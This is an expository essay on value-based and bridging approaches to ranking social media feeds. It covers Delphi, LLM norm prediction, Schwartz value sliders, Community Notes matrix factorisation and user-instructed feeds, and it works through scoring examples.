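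*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argued that a system like Delphi would be unsafe however accurate it was. Although Delphi's makers called it descriptive, the paper argued that answering "it's wrong" amounts to telling people what to do. It also argued that an average of opinions at one moment can't stand in for ethics, because ethics changes as people argue and dissent. Delphi's training data also mixed morality with other things. For example, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound advice but hardly a moral judgement.

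Part of this objection applies to feeds. A ranking system can move a post down based on a judgement that the post is wrong, without telling readers so, and readers who never see the post can't disagree with that judgement.

Some of Delphi's makers later built a system that gives reasons on several sides instead of a verdict. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each of 31,000 situations that people had typed into the Delphi demonstration. They then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the results. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour. People decide how much each should count. The most developed proposal for feeds also has a model identify values and someone else weigh them.

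Meanwhile, general-purpose models became good at predicting everyday norms without special moral training. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of a behaviour and a setting, such as crying on a bus. The models predicted the average rating for each combination on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of the participants.

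The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models had to guess the average. A person can know that others disapprove of kissing at the cinema and still see nothing wrong with it. The models also tended to make the same mistakes as one another. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people, perhaps thinking of prayer books, rated it 6.4. Still, a company that wants a model with a working knowledge of American manners no longer has to build a specialized one like Delphi.

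### Telling the feed what you want

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon suggested that people should be able to tell a recommender their long-term goals in plain language, such as "become more physically fit" or "spend more time with friends". The system would then adjust its recommendations slightly, for example by showing more instructional videos or promoting nearby social events more insistently. They also suggested a monthly summary of how a user's time was divided between politics, sports, entertainment and education, with a simple way to ask for a different split.

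They argued for language partly on practical grounds. Facebook already let people choose whose posts to rank higher, but almost nobody used the setting because it took too much effort. Nearly everyone can describe what they want, and a sentence carries far more information than a tap. More speculatively, they argued that people learn values partly from stories, holy books and moral claims, so text may record human values unusually well.

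They described a goal for researchers, but a large step was missing. A wish to spend more time with friends doesn't determine how many points a particular video should get.

### From a survey scale to a ranking score

Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023), fill in this step with tools from social science. Their recipe has four parts:

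1. Find an established social science measure of the value in question.
2. Turn its survey questions or its codebook, the written rules that raters follow, into a prompt for a language model.
3. Check the model's ratings against those of trained people.
4. Add the ratings to the platform's ranking formula.

They call the result a societal objective function, and hope for a large repository of tested measures that any platform could use. Their working example comes from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023), which started with a scale that political scientists use to measure anti-democratic attitudes. The scale covers eight things: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the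 parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and biased evaluation of politicised facts.

The scale measures people's attitudes, so it can't be applied directly to posts. In a typical question, a party's supporters say how justified violence would be if the other party won more races at the next election. Jia and colleagues instead rated each post by how far it would promote each of the eight attitudes in its audience. They gave it 1, 2 or 3 points per attitude, so a post's total runs from 8 to 24.

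The prompt for partisan violence shows what this translation involves. It defines the attitude as "willingness to use violent tactics against outpartisans", gives examples such as sending threats, and lists three factors to look for:

- **A:** support for partisan violence
- **B1:** partisan name-calling
- **B2:** emotion or exaggeration

A post with none of these gets a 1. A post without A but with B1 or B2 gets a 2, and one with all three gets a 3. GPT-4 also has to give a reason for its rating.

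Under these rules, a post that insults the other party without any hint of violence gets a 2 for supporting violence. A calmly worded post arguing that violence is justified has factor A but neither of the others, so none of the three ratings applies and the model has to rate it without a rule. A revised prompt could fix both problems, but Bernstein and colleagues accept that some gap will always remain between a value and its measure. They also accept that a system maximising the measure may exploit the gap, and cite Facebook's attempt to encourage conversation between friends, which spread more misinformation.

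Jia and colleagues first tested the measure without a model. Two members of the team rated 405 posts by hand, drawn from a collection of 10,000 political posts on Facebook. The team used these ratings to build feeds that put the highest-scoring posts at the bottom, hid them behind a warning or replaced them, and tested in an online experiment whether the feeds reduced animosity between the parties. After that experiment, they used 205 of the posts to refine prompts for GPT-4 and kept the other 200 for a final test, in which GPT-4's totals correlated at 0.75 with the human totals. They then repeated the experiment with the feed ordered by GPT-4's ratings.

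On a working platform, the score would become one more term in the weighted sum. In the earlier example, the calm post scored 0.075 and the provocative one 0.165 under X's August weights. Suppose the provocative post is about politics and the model gives it 17 points for anti-democratic attitudes, while the calm one gets the minimum of 8. If the platform subtracts 0.01 for each point, the nine extra points cancel the provocative post's lead of 0.09. If it subtracts more, the calm post comes first. No survey or codebook shows whether 0.01 is the right amount, so somebody at the company would have to choose the amount, as they already choose the weight on a reply.

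Supporters expect these choices to be less painful than they sound. In the Stanford HAI article, Bernstein and his co-authors blame the state of feeds more on a failure of imagination than on political impasse. They think a feed could improve on several of the values at stake at once, because platforms have never directly measured most of them.

Among posts with nearly the same predicted engagement, some will be much nastier than others, and a ranking system that doesn't measure nastiness can't take that difference into account. If the platform adds such a measure to the ranking score, it can move milder posts above nastier ones with almost no loss of engagement. But as the weight on that measure rises, these swaps run out, and the platform has to give up engagement, or one value for another.

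### Nineteen values, each with a slider

Jia and colleagues' score is built to find one kind of political harm, and most posts aren't political. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, wanted a vocabulary that would fit nearly any post and nearly any user. They took it from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values has been through decades of testing in many countries. Its current version has 19 values in four groups, listed here under the simpler names that users saw:

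| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure |
| Personal growth | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Stability | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Selflessness | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours such as caring and equality have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues preferred his theory to longer lists of values because it shows these relationships. The Alexandria library, for example, covers more value systems but doesn't record which values are in tension.

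GPT-4o scores each post on all 19 values at once. The prompt contains the definitions, two posts that the researchers scored by hand, and the new post with its images and the titles of any links. A score of 1 means the post reflects the value slightly, and a 6 means it reflects the value strongly. A 0 means the value is absent or the post goes against it.

Each user then gives every value a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight asks for more of the value, a negative weight asks for less, and zero leaves it out. The formula has the same form as X's, with values in place of predicted actions:

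**score = Σ (user's weight for a value × post's score for that value)**

Each post's total is the dot product of the user's weights and the post's scores across the 19 values. The software sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest and keeps tied posts in the order that X had given them.

Consider three real posts from the paper. In the first, someone announces a White House initiative on women's health research. In the second, an author explains how to get promoted, having become a vice president at Amazon. The third is from a person filming in a war zone, who reports that snipers have shot people carrying white flags. The researchers scored the first and third themselves, as the two examples for the prompt, and GPT-4o scored the second. These are the scores that matter here:

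| Post | Caring | Equality | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health research | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Getting promoted | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| White flags | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one user, Maya, sets caring to 1, equality and achievement to 0.5, and power to −0.5. Another, Tom, sets achievement to 1, power to 0.25, and caring to −0.5. Both leave every other value at zero.

| Post | Maya's total | Tom's total |
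|---|---|---|
| Health research | 4 + 2.5 = **6.5** | **−2** |
| Getting promoted | 3 − 1.5 = **1.5** | 6 + 0.75 = **6.75** |
| White flags | 6 + 2.5 = **8.5** | **−3** |

Maya's feed shows the post about the white flags first, then the one about health research, then the one about career advice. Tom's feed shows the same posts in reverse order. The ranking doesn't use predictions of how either user will react.

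Maya asked for caring, and she may be surprised that the top post in her feed reports a child's death. The score is reasonable because the post is full of concern for other people. But a feed ranked for caring may not be gentle or pleasant, so value ranking may not make social media less upsetting.

A score of 0 means only that a post doesn't express a value, so it doesn't separate posts that oppose the value from posts unrelated to it. Suppose that a fourth post mocks refugees and expresses none of the values that Maya and Tom have set. It gets 0 for caring, the same as a picture of a cat. In Maya's feed the two tie, so whichever X had ranked higher stays ahead. In Tom's, the mocking post outranks both the health research and the white flags, because 0 is higher than −2. Turning tolerance up to 1 raises tolerant posts but lowers an intolerant one only by putting other posts above it. A user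 who is mainly tired of cruelty would be better served by a measure designed to detect it, like the one Jia and colleagues use for political hostility. One formula could easily combine the two kinds of score.

### Whether people recognise the result

A slider labelled "tolerance" is of little use if people can't see a difference when they move it. That could happen if the definitions confuse users, the model misreads posts, or the sum of 19 terms is mostly noise. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people could pick out feeds ranked by their values.

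The first study had 141 American participants. A browser extension collected posts from each person's For You feed on X, and a 57-item questionnaire identified their strongest values. In each of four rounds, the software ranked a fresh pool of up to about 270 posts by one of these values alone. Participants saw the top 20 posts next to the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and chose which feed contained more of that value.

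Participants were right 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Fifty-two of them got all four rounds right, about six times as many as would be expected by chance. Some values were much easier to spot than others. People identified a feed ranked for caring in 89.7% of rounds and one ranked for independent actions in 62.0%. For respect, which the theory defines as avoiding upsetting or harming others, they were right in 47.1% of rounds, no better than chance. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a more civil feed, though it rests on only 17 rounds.

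In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders that immediately re-ranked their feed. Everyone saw 19 sliders, but depending on their group, they could move only one, up to two, three, four or five, or all 19. They then tried to pick out their feed in four new pairs. They were right 63.4% of the time overall, 72.6% if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more. Most of the drop in accuracy came between using one slider and using several, and using still more made no significant difference.

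These percentages probably overstate how often participants recognised their feed, since someone who can't tell the feeds apart will still be right half the time. If participants either recognised their feed or guessed, a success rate of 61.5% means they recognised it in about 23% of rounds. For a single slider, the same calculation gives 45%.

The figure may be low partly because X's feed already contained some of what people had asked for. A smaller follow-up instead compared participants' feeds with a random shuffle of the same posts. Participants who could move all 19 sliders picked out their own feed 69.4% of the time, compared with 61.0% when the alternative was X's ranking.

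Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how far people's chosen rankings departed from X's, using Kendall's tau, a statistic based on how many pairs of posts are in the same order in both rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Over 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move every slider, the average was 0.06. This means about 53% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, barely more than the 50% expected if one had been shuffled. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

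The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values that users want to see. The tau of around zero does show that X's order barely correlated with the order people's sliders produced. But a random shuffle would give a similar tau, so the figure can't show that the new order was better.

Other findings also suggest that the sliders captured something real. Participants' settings mostly agreed with their answers to the values questionnaire, though only moderately (the average correlation was 0.39). The feeds they made also differed from X's in a consistent direction. In X's order, pleasure and novelty were the strongest values, and values centred on the self were on average more than twice as strong as those centred on other people. In the re-ranked feeds, posts about the welfare of others gained the most.

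Interviews with 13 other people, who talked through their choices as they made them, suggest that slider settings reflect more than people's values. One person turned up achievement to see more posts about AI, then found that it also brought up a motivational speaker they liked. Another cared about nature but turned it down because on Twitter people would "amplify the worst part of it". Both uses of the tool were sensible, but they mean that a platform couldn't safely infer what people believe from their slider settings.

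### Expressing a value and promoting it

The Schwartz scores describe what a post expresses, not how it affects readers. The white-flag post expresses caring, but one reader may respond with compassion while another ends up hating the soldiers. A sermon on tolerance can irritate people and make them less tolerant. Jia and colleagues' prompts come closer to measuring influence because they have a model rate what a post would promote in its audience, but the rating is still the model's interpretation of the text. Only an experiment on readers can show whether seeing more posts that express tolerance makes them more tolerant.

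GPT-4o receives the words, pictures and links in each post but not the account it comes from, so a company's praise for its own generosity could score as highly for caring as the same words from someone the company had helped.

Participants also used the system for only a single session, and were asked which feed matched their values, not which one they wanted to read. People might recognise the feed they had designed and still go back to the other one, for the same reasons that stated preferences are hard to rely on.

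Both experiments were also limited to reordering posts that X had already chosen to show each participant. Someone who gives humility full weight therefore sees the humblest of the posts that X expected them to react to, and if none of those posts expresses humility, the slider does nothing. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues left predicted engagement out of their formula because X had already selected every post for it. Their system ranks by values within a set chosen for engagement, and the near-zero correlation applies only to the order of posts within that set.

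A platform could go further by scoring posts before that selection. This might take less computation than it sounds, because a post's 19 value scores are the same for everyone, so a model would need to read each post only once. Each user's ranking then takes 19 multiplications per post. X, by contrast, has to predict reactions separately for every pairing of a viewer and a post.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect that any company adopting their method would combine it with engagement ranking, because engagement brings in revenue. If people then liked and replied to the posts that their values brought to the top, the engagement model would learn to supply more posts of that kind. If they scrolled past them, it would supply fewer, and the sliders would have fewer such posts to move up.

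## Ranking by approval across opposed groups

Someone has to choose the values in value ranking, and people who disagree about politics will probably disagree about that choice too. Supporters of an approach called bridging think a platform can avoid much of this argument. They say it doesn't need to judge which posts are good if it can find the posts that people on opposing sides both endorse.

The researcher Aviv Ovadya made an early case for this kind of ranking in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). He argued mainly from incentives. Politicians, journalists and others who need attention will supply whatever the ranking rewards, so a feed that rewards division gets more of it. A feed that rewarded posts for winning approval from opposed groups would give the same people a reason to make sense to their opponents.

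Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal of bridging as more mutual understanding and trust across divides. They don't want to end disagreement or move everyone to the centre. They also don't want simply to show people more posts from the other side, because that can make relations worse. The signal they find most promising is "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who normally disagree. For example, a conservative might approve of a liberal's post about immigration because it describes conservatives fairly, and still reject its conclusion.

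A platform can identify posts with diverse approval from people's reactions, without analyzing the content, or it can have a model read each post and estimate how each side would react.

### Learning from ratings

Community Notes, the best-known system that learns from ratings, adds labels to posts instead of ranking them. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", a rule that favours whichever side has more raters.

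Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this rule with matrix factorisation, a technique that companies also use to recommend films. It predicts every rating with one formula:

**predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software adjusts all the numbers on the right side of the formula until the predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. It doesn't use the text of the notes or any data on how the raters vote in elections. But if two groups of raters keep disagreeing about the same notes, the best fit gives one group positive viewpoint numbers and the other negative ones. The product at the end of the formula is then positive when a rater and a note are on the same side, and negative when they aren't.

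The note's helpfulness is the support that remains after the model accounts for viewpoint and leniency. X publishes a note only if this number reaches a threshold, usually 0.40.

Suppose that raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right +1, that nobody is especially lenient, and that the overall mean is 0.3. Two notes get 100 ratings each:

| | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Share "helpful" | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
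|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | **0.2** |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | **0.5** |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. For Note B, it predicts 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for everyone. Note A is more popular and would have passed the old 84% rule, which Note B would have failed, but only Note B appears under the new rule. Another 900 raters on the left who rated Note A "helpful" would raise its share of "helpful" ratings to 99% but leave its helpfulness at 0.2.

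If only the left had rated a note, and everyone had liked it, the ratings alone couldn't show whether the note was excellent or merely partisan. Wojcik and colleagues settle such cases with a penalty on large numbers, which is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint. The model therefore explains as much as it can by viewpoint. With the numbers above, a note with unanimous support from the left and no ratings from the right would get a helpfulness of just under 0.12. (The penalty also shrinks the scores in the table slightly, but Note B still passes and Note A still fails.)

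The new rule seems to have picked better notes. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The team used this same survey to select the algorithm, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%, though that survey also included notes that scored too low for Twitter to show.

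Some evidence also supports Ovadya's point about incentives. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares Community Notes before and after the bridging algorithm arrived in March 2022. Contributors and notes became less ideologically divided, while note quality stayed the same. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in who volunteered.

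### Community Notes in 2026

The system still has the same formula at its core, with many additions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes extra models for particular topics and groups of raters, and a rule that excludes any note whose own viewpoint is 0.5 or more from the middle. Note A would also fail that test. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems.

Most notes on X never appear. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.9% of notes had "helpful" status in January 2025, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. In practice, a note needs about 10 ratings, and many never get them.

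Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes, though only people can rate them. X's team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86%. One AI writer, which the team runs, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. X trained it partly on what raters had found helpful. A second model uses early ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, to withdraw notes that look unlikely to succeed. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but X now has much more influence over the notes they choose from.

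To rank a feed this way, a platform would score posts as Community Notes scores notes. It already has much of what it needs. A component like X's Phoenix uses lists of numbers to find posts close to a user's tastes, and the same lists could also help find posts that appeal to users with very different tastes.

In June 2025, X began asking some Community Notes contributors to rate ordinary posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported that X would use their answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like. According to Social Media Today, X said at the time that the ratings wouldn't affect a post's reach but might later help to "spotlight" such posts.

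Likes are far more plentiful than ratings, but they are weaker evidence. Community Notes raters answer a specific question about whether a note is helpful. People like posts for many reasons, such as a joke, a friendship with the author or an appealing photo, and a score based on likes would not distinguish between them.

### Reading the post instead

A model that reads text can score a post before anyone has reacted to it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built several feeds that work this way. In a six-month trial, they found that five alternative feeds together slightly reduced affective polarization.

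Two of the feeds used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that began as a toxicity classifier. Jigsaw has since added experimental classifiers for "bridging" attributes, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One feed ranked posts and comments by their average score on these attributes. The other also subtracted the average score for negative attributes such as insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.

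A different feed, called Diverse Approval, used a language model to judge whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. It then replaced posts on political and social issues with other such posts that passed this test.

The Perspective feeds favour qualities that people expect to earn agreement, but they don't measure agreement itself. A compassionate post about refugees, or about unborn children, may appeal to only one side, and toxicity classifiers can misclassify a dialect as hostile. Diverse Approval comes closer to the original idea, but it relies on a language model to predict how two average voters would respond, and nobody has asked actual voters. Community Notes offers a way to check such predictions, since a platform could compare them with ratings from real people in both camps.

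Ovadya preferred ranking systems that avoid reading content where possible, partly because software often understood local languages worst in the places where feeds did most harm. Language models have since weakened that argument, and systems that rely on ratings can also work less well in some languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. The gap disappeared when they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, so it was mostly due to a shortage of raters for Greek notes.

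### When agreement misleads

Opposed groups can agree on something that is wrong. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice, shared by some people on the left and the right, against a disadvantaged minority. In other cases, only one group accepts the truth. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, writes that the claim that elections are rigged has become "MAGA catechism". An accurate note on such a claim may never win enough support from both sides, and a note halfway between the two positions would be false.

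Supporters can reply that cross-party approval has so far coincided with accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. Community Notes usually fails by showing no note, because it withholds notes the camps can't agree on. But a feed has to fill every slot, so a true report that one camp hates would lose its place to a post that both camps like. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may need extra constraints for such cases, but then someone still has to judge content.

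Placing people on a single line between two camps also misses disagreements that don't follow that line. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million public ratings, giving every rater and note a second viewpoint score. This score was largely independent of left and right, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second score's range and 11.7% of those furthest from the middle.

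This doesn't prove that X wrongly rejected the others. Their helpfulness scores stayed low even with the second line, and some may be worse notes. But X's model can't detect that a distinct group of raters supports them. The obvious fix is to add more lines. In 2022, Twitter's team expected to do so once it had more data, but the system still uses one. Extra lines would not help a minority too small to affect where they fall, and if every group had to approve a note, very few notes might be approved.

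Raters who often dissent can also have their votes excluded. In the 2022 version, a rater's votes counted only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the notes' provisional labels. Together with other filters, this removed about half of all raters. The filter was meant to exclude careless and malicious raters, but it can't easily distinguish them from people who are often outvoted and right. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research arguing that the pressure to agree moves minority raters towards the majority, and that a system should weight raters by their reliability instead.

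Ovadya and Thorburn worry that the posts with the widest approval will be harmless ones, such as cat videos, that do nothing for political understanding. Diverse Approval addresses this by requiring its replacement posts to be about political or social issues. That requirement doesn't help protest movements that aim to make comfortable people uncomfortable. Some critics think even destructive conflict can drive social change, and a feed that rewards broad approval would make such movements less visible.

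Any bridging system also has to work out who disagrees with whom. If it infers this from ratings, people don't have to declare their politics, but the system has to estimate a political position for every rater. In a feed, that would include ordinary users. The language-model version avoids these estimates by naming two parties in advance, which suits the United States better than a country with several major parties.

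Finally, people can organise to get notes shown or blocked. Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated raters could lift some weak notes over the threshold, and say that X has since deployed countermeasures. Blocking a note may take less effort, because requiring approval from both sides gives each something close to a veto. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its owner's posts as unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) likewise found that negative ratings from a small group of dissimilar raters help cause displayed notes to disappear. Such ratings may be sincere, and sometimes the note should be removed. Bridging is still harder to manipulate than a simple vote count,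 which anyone with enough accounts on one side can win.

### What bridging assumes about morality

Value ranking scores a post by the values it expresses, whereas bridging scores it by who approves of it. The war-zone post about white flags came first in Maya's feed and last in Tom's. In a bridging system that learns from ratings, its score would depend on whether people who sympathise with opposite sides of that war both thought it worth reading. The score would be the same in both feeds, and Maya's and Tom's own values would affect it only through their ratings.

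Compared with value ranking, bridging therefore assumes less about which values are right but more about whose agreement counts. One defence of bridging is that approval from opponents is evidence of quality, since loyalty can't explain it. This defence fails when the groups share a mistake. Another is that people who have to live together should give public attention to what they can jointly accept, whether or not it is best. This is a claim about fairness, so it still holds if the groups occasionally share a mistake, but it offers little to a minority that had no part in the agreement.

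Both defences also work only if the opposing groups deserve a say. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that many people would refuse to build bridges to a group that rejects human rights. Somebody has to decide which divides a feed should help bridge, because a pattern of ratings doesn't show which ones it should.

The parts of the goal can also conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties but increased their support for partisan violence. A platform deciding whether to use it would have to judge which effect matters more.

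## Who should choose the values

Every kind of ranking described so far requires somebody to decide things such as how heavily to penalise hostility or which two camps have to agree. At present the platform decides, which can mean a team of engineers or one person. Tom's Guide's headline *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* fairly describes how these decisions are made at X. The alternatives are to let each user choose, or to choose together through a public process.

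Leaving the choice with the company has some advantages. It can test a change on a sample of users before imposing it on everyone, and people know whom to blame when a feed goes wrong. But a single set of rules works badly when users want different things. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who built the system of value sliders, note that some people never want to see misinformation, while others want to know which false stories their relatives are reading so they can talk with them about it. They also cite cases in which members of minority groups repeated racist language to condemn it, and platforms mistook the posts for hate speech.

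Better software might fix mistakes like these, but a few companies would still decide what billions of people pay attention to, and those people couldn't vote them out.

### The case for users

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, by Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), contains the fullest argument that users should choose the values. They object to how recommenders work, whatever the wider effects. They don't rely on the claim that recommenders cause polarization or abuse, because they consider the evidence on that mixed.

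A conventional recommender infers what a post is like largely from who stops to look at it, and what a user likes by comparing that user's behaviour with everyone else's. Both steps depend on recording nearly everything people do in the app. This also concentrates power, because more records improve predictions, better predictions attract more users, and more users leave more records, which makes the biggest platforms hard for competitors to catch up with. An older proposal called middleware would let people choose an outside company to rank their feed. Lazar and colleagues say it has largely stalled because platforms, citing competition and data-protection law, won't share their behavioural records.

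They also object to "narrow behaviourism", which means inferring what people want mainly from what they do. Critics of engagement ranking point out that clicks can differ from considered preferences, but some preferences don't show up in behaviour at all. Someone may care a great deal about living in a country where political debate works, but nothing they can tap in the app would register that.

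Lazar and colleagues argue that, as a result, people lose some control over their own attention. They can retrain a feed only by scrolling for a long time or by blunt measures such as muting words. Trust also suffers, because people who believe that an algorithm steers their opponents may attribute disagreement to manipulation and stop taking it seriously.

The proposed remedy is an agent, a language model that can carry out a series of actions, such as running searches and opening pages. The user describes in words what they want, and the agent saves this in a profile that the user can read and correct. It also keeps a record of what it has shown recently. It then finds posts and ranks them, and could combine friends' posts from Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon into one feed. The agent can explain why a post is there, and the user can change the instruction behind it. Lazar (2024),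 in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and expects them to learn people's values by discussing them.

A platform that adds value scores to its own formula would deliver only part of this. Lazar and colleagues expect models built inside the large firms to reflect the firms' incentives, so they want researchers to build models outside those firms. Capable models that anyone can download make such work more practical, and a model that can read a post doesn't need millions of people's records to judge it. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which written preference profiles did about as well as matrix factorisation, the technique behind Community Notes.

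The argument about surveillance is weaker than the rest. An agent can do without a history of clicks, but it needs a plain-language account of what a person wants and believes, which could be more revealing to anyone who gets hold of it. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say users must keep tight control of such profiles. Companies have reasons to want them, however. Meta already uses people's interactions with its AI assistant to personalise the ads they see, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*.

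### Feeds that take instructions

Several large platforms now let users describe in writing what they want in their feeds. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that the request changes the feed for three days, and that other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. In June, Meta added a private version called Your Algo, where requests last one, three or seven days. In August, Google announced that people could adjust Discover, its feed of recommended articles, in their own words, according to 1492.vision's *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026). MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) reported that Facebook did the same for its main feed and short videos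 in October.

Instagram shows people the topics that shape their recommendations and lets them adjust the list. The tool reached the main feed in June, but Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that it doesn't help anyone who wants more posts from accounts they follow.

It is unclear how many people use any of this. WebWire's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*, a copy of Meta's announcement of Your Algo, gives no figure for how many people use either feature on Threads.

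These tools are a long way from letting people choose the values of a feed. Most of the published examples concern topics, and on Threads requests last at most a week. Someone who asks for more basketball gets it, but the posts are presumably still ordered by predicted reactions. Сизов (2026), in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* ("The next step in the evolution of social networks"), observes that customised feeds also help the companies raise engagement, since they show people what they are most likely to consume. But written requests can go beyond topics, and one of 1492.vision's examples for Discover, "less anxiety-inducing news", is close to asking for a value.

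Bluesky, a smaller network built on an open protocol, gives people much more to choose from. Users can subscribe to different feed algorithms, and outside tools such as SkyFeed and Graze help them write their own. In September 2026, Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced a feed called MySky, which grew partly out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the feed's settings panel shows the whole ranking pipeline exactly as it runs. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) opens with the question of why companies should get to decide how people experience these apps at all.

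Bluesky also has an AI tool, Attie, which started out building feeds from users' descriptions and has since expanded to games and websites (Mitchell, 2026, *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*). But people who want control of their feed don't necessarily want an AI to run it for them. In March, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* that what looked like the vast majority of Bluesky's users had reacted badly to the company's latest AI project.

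### Seventy-eight values to choose from

Unlike these features, the browser extension in *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows people which values they might ask for. The researchers began with 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a catalogue of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped values that a model couldn't find in any post and merged those that often appeared in the same posts, which left 78. The final list includes grand values such as equality and wisdom, and everyday ones such as humour and freedom from spam.

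The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's For You feed on X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 2 on every value the user has selected, and the software reorders the posts using the same kind of weighted sum as the Schwartz sliders. This takes five to ten seconds.

Kolluri and colleagues first watched 12 people use it. Each started with one of the six lists and then got the whole library, which ten of them preferred. One participant saw a lot of political posts after setting some values, wondered which settings were responsible, changed them and noticed a big difference. Another came across "obedient" in the list, thought of videos about "trad wives" and decided they didn't want any of that. People often seem to find out what they want from a feed by looking at the options.

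In a larger experiment with 257 people, 44 got the full library and the rest got a single list. They had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Those with the full library set nearly half of the 78 values on average. They mostly wanted cheerful, useful and imaginative posts, and less spam. They also wanted less "restraint", and as many of them lowered collectivism as lowered spam.

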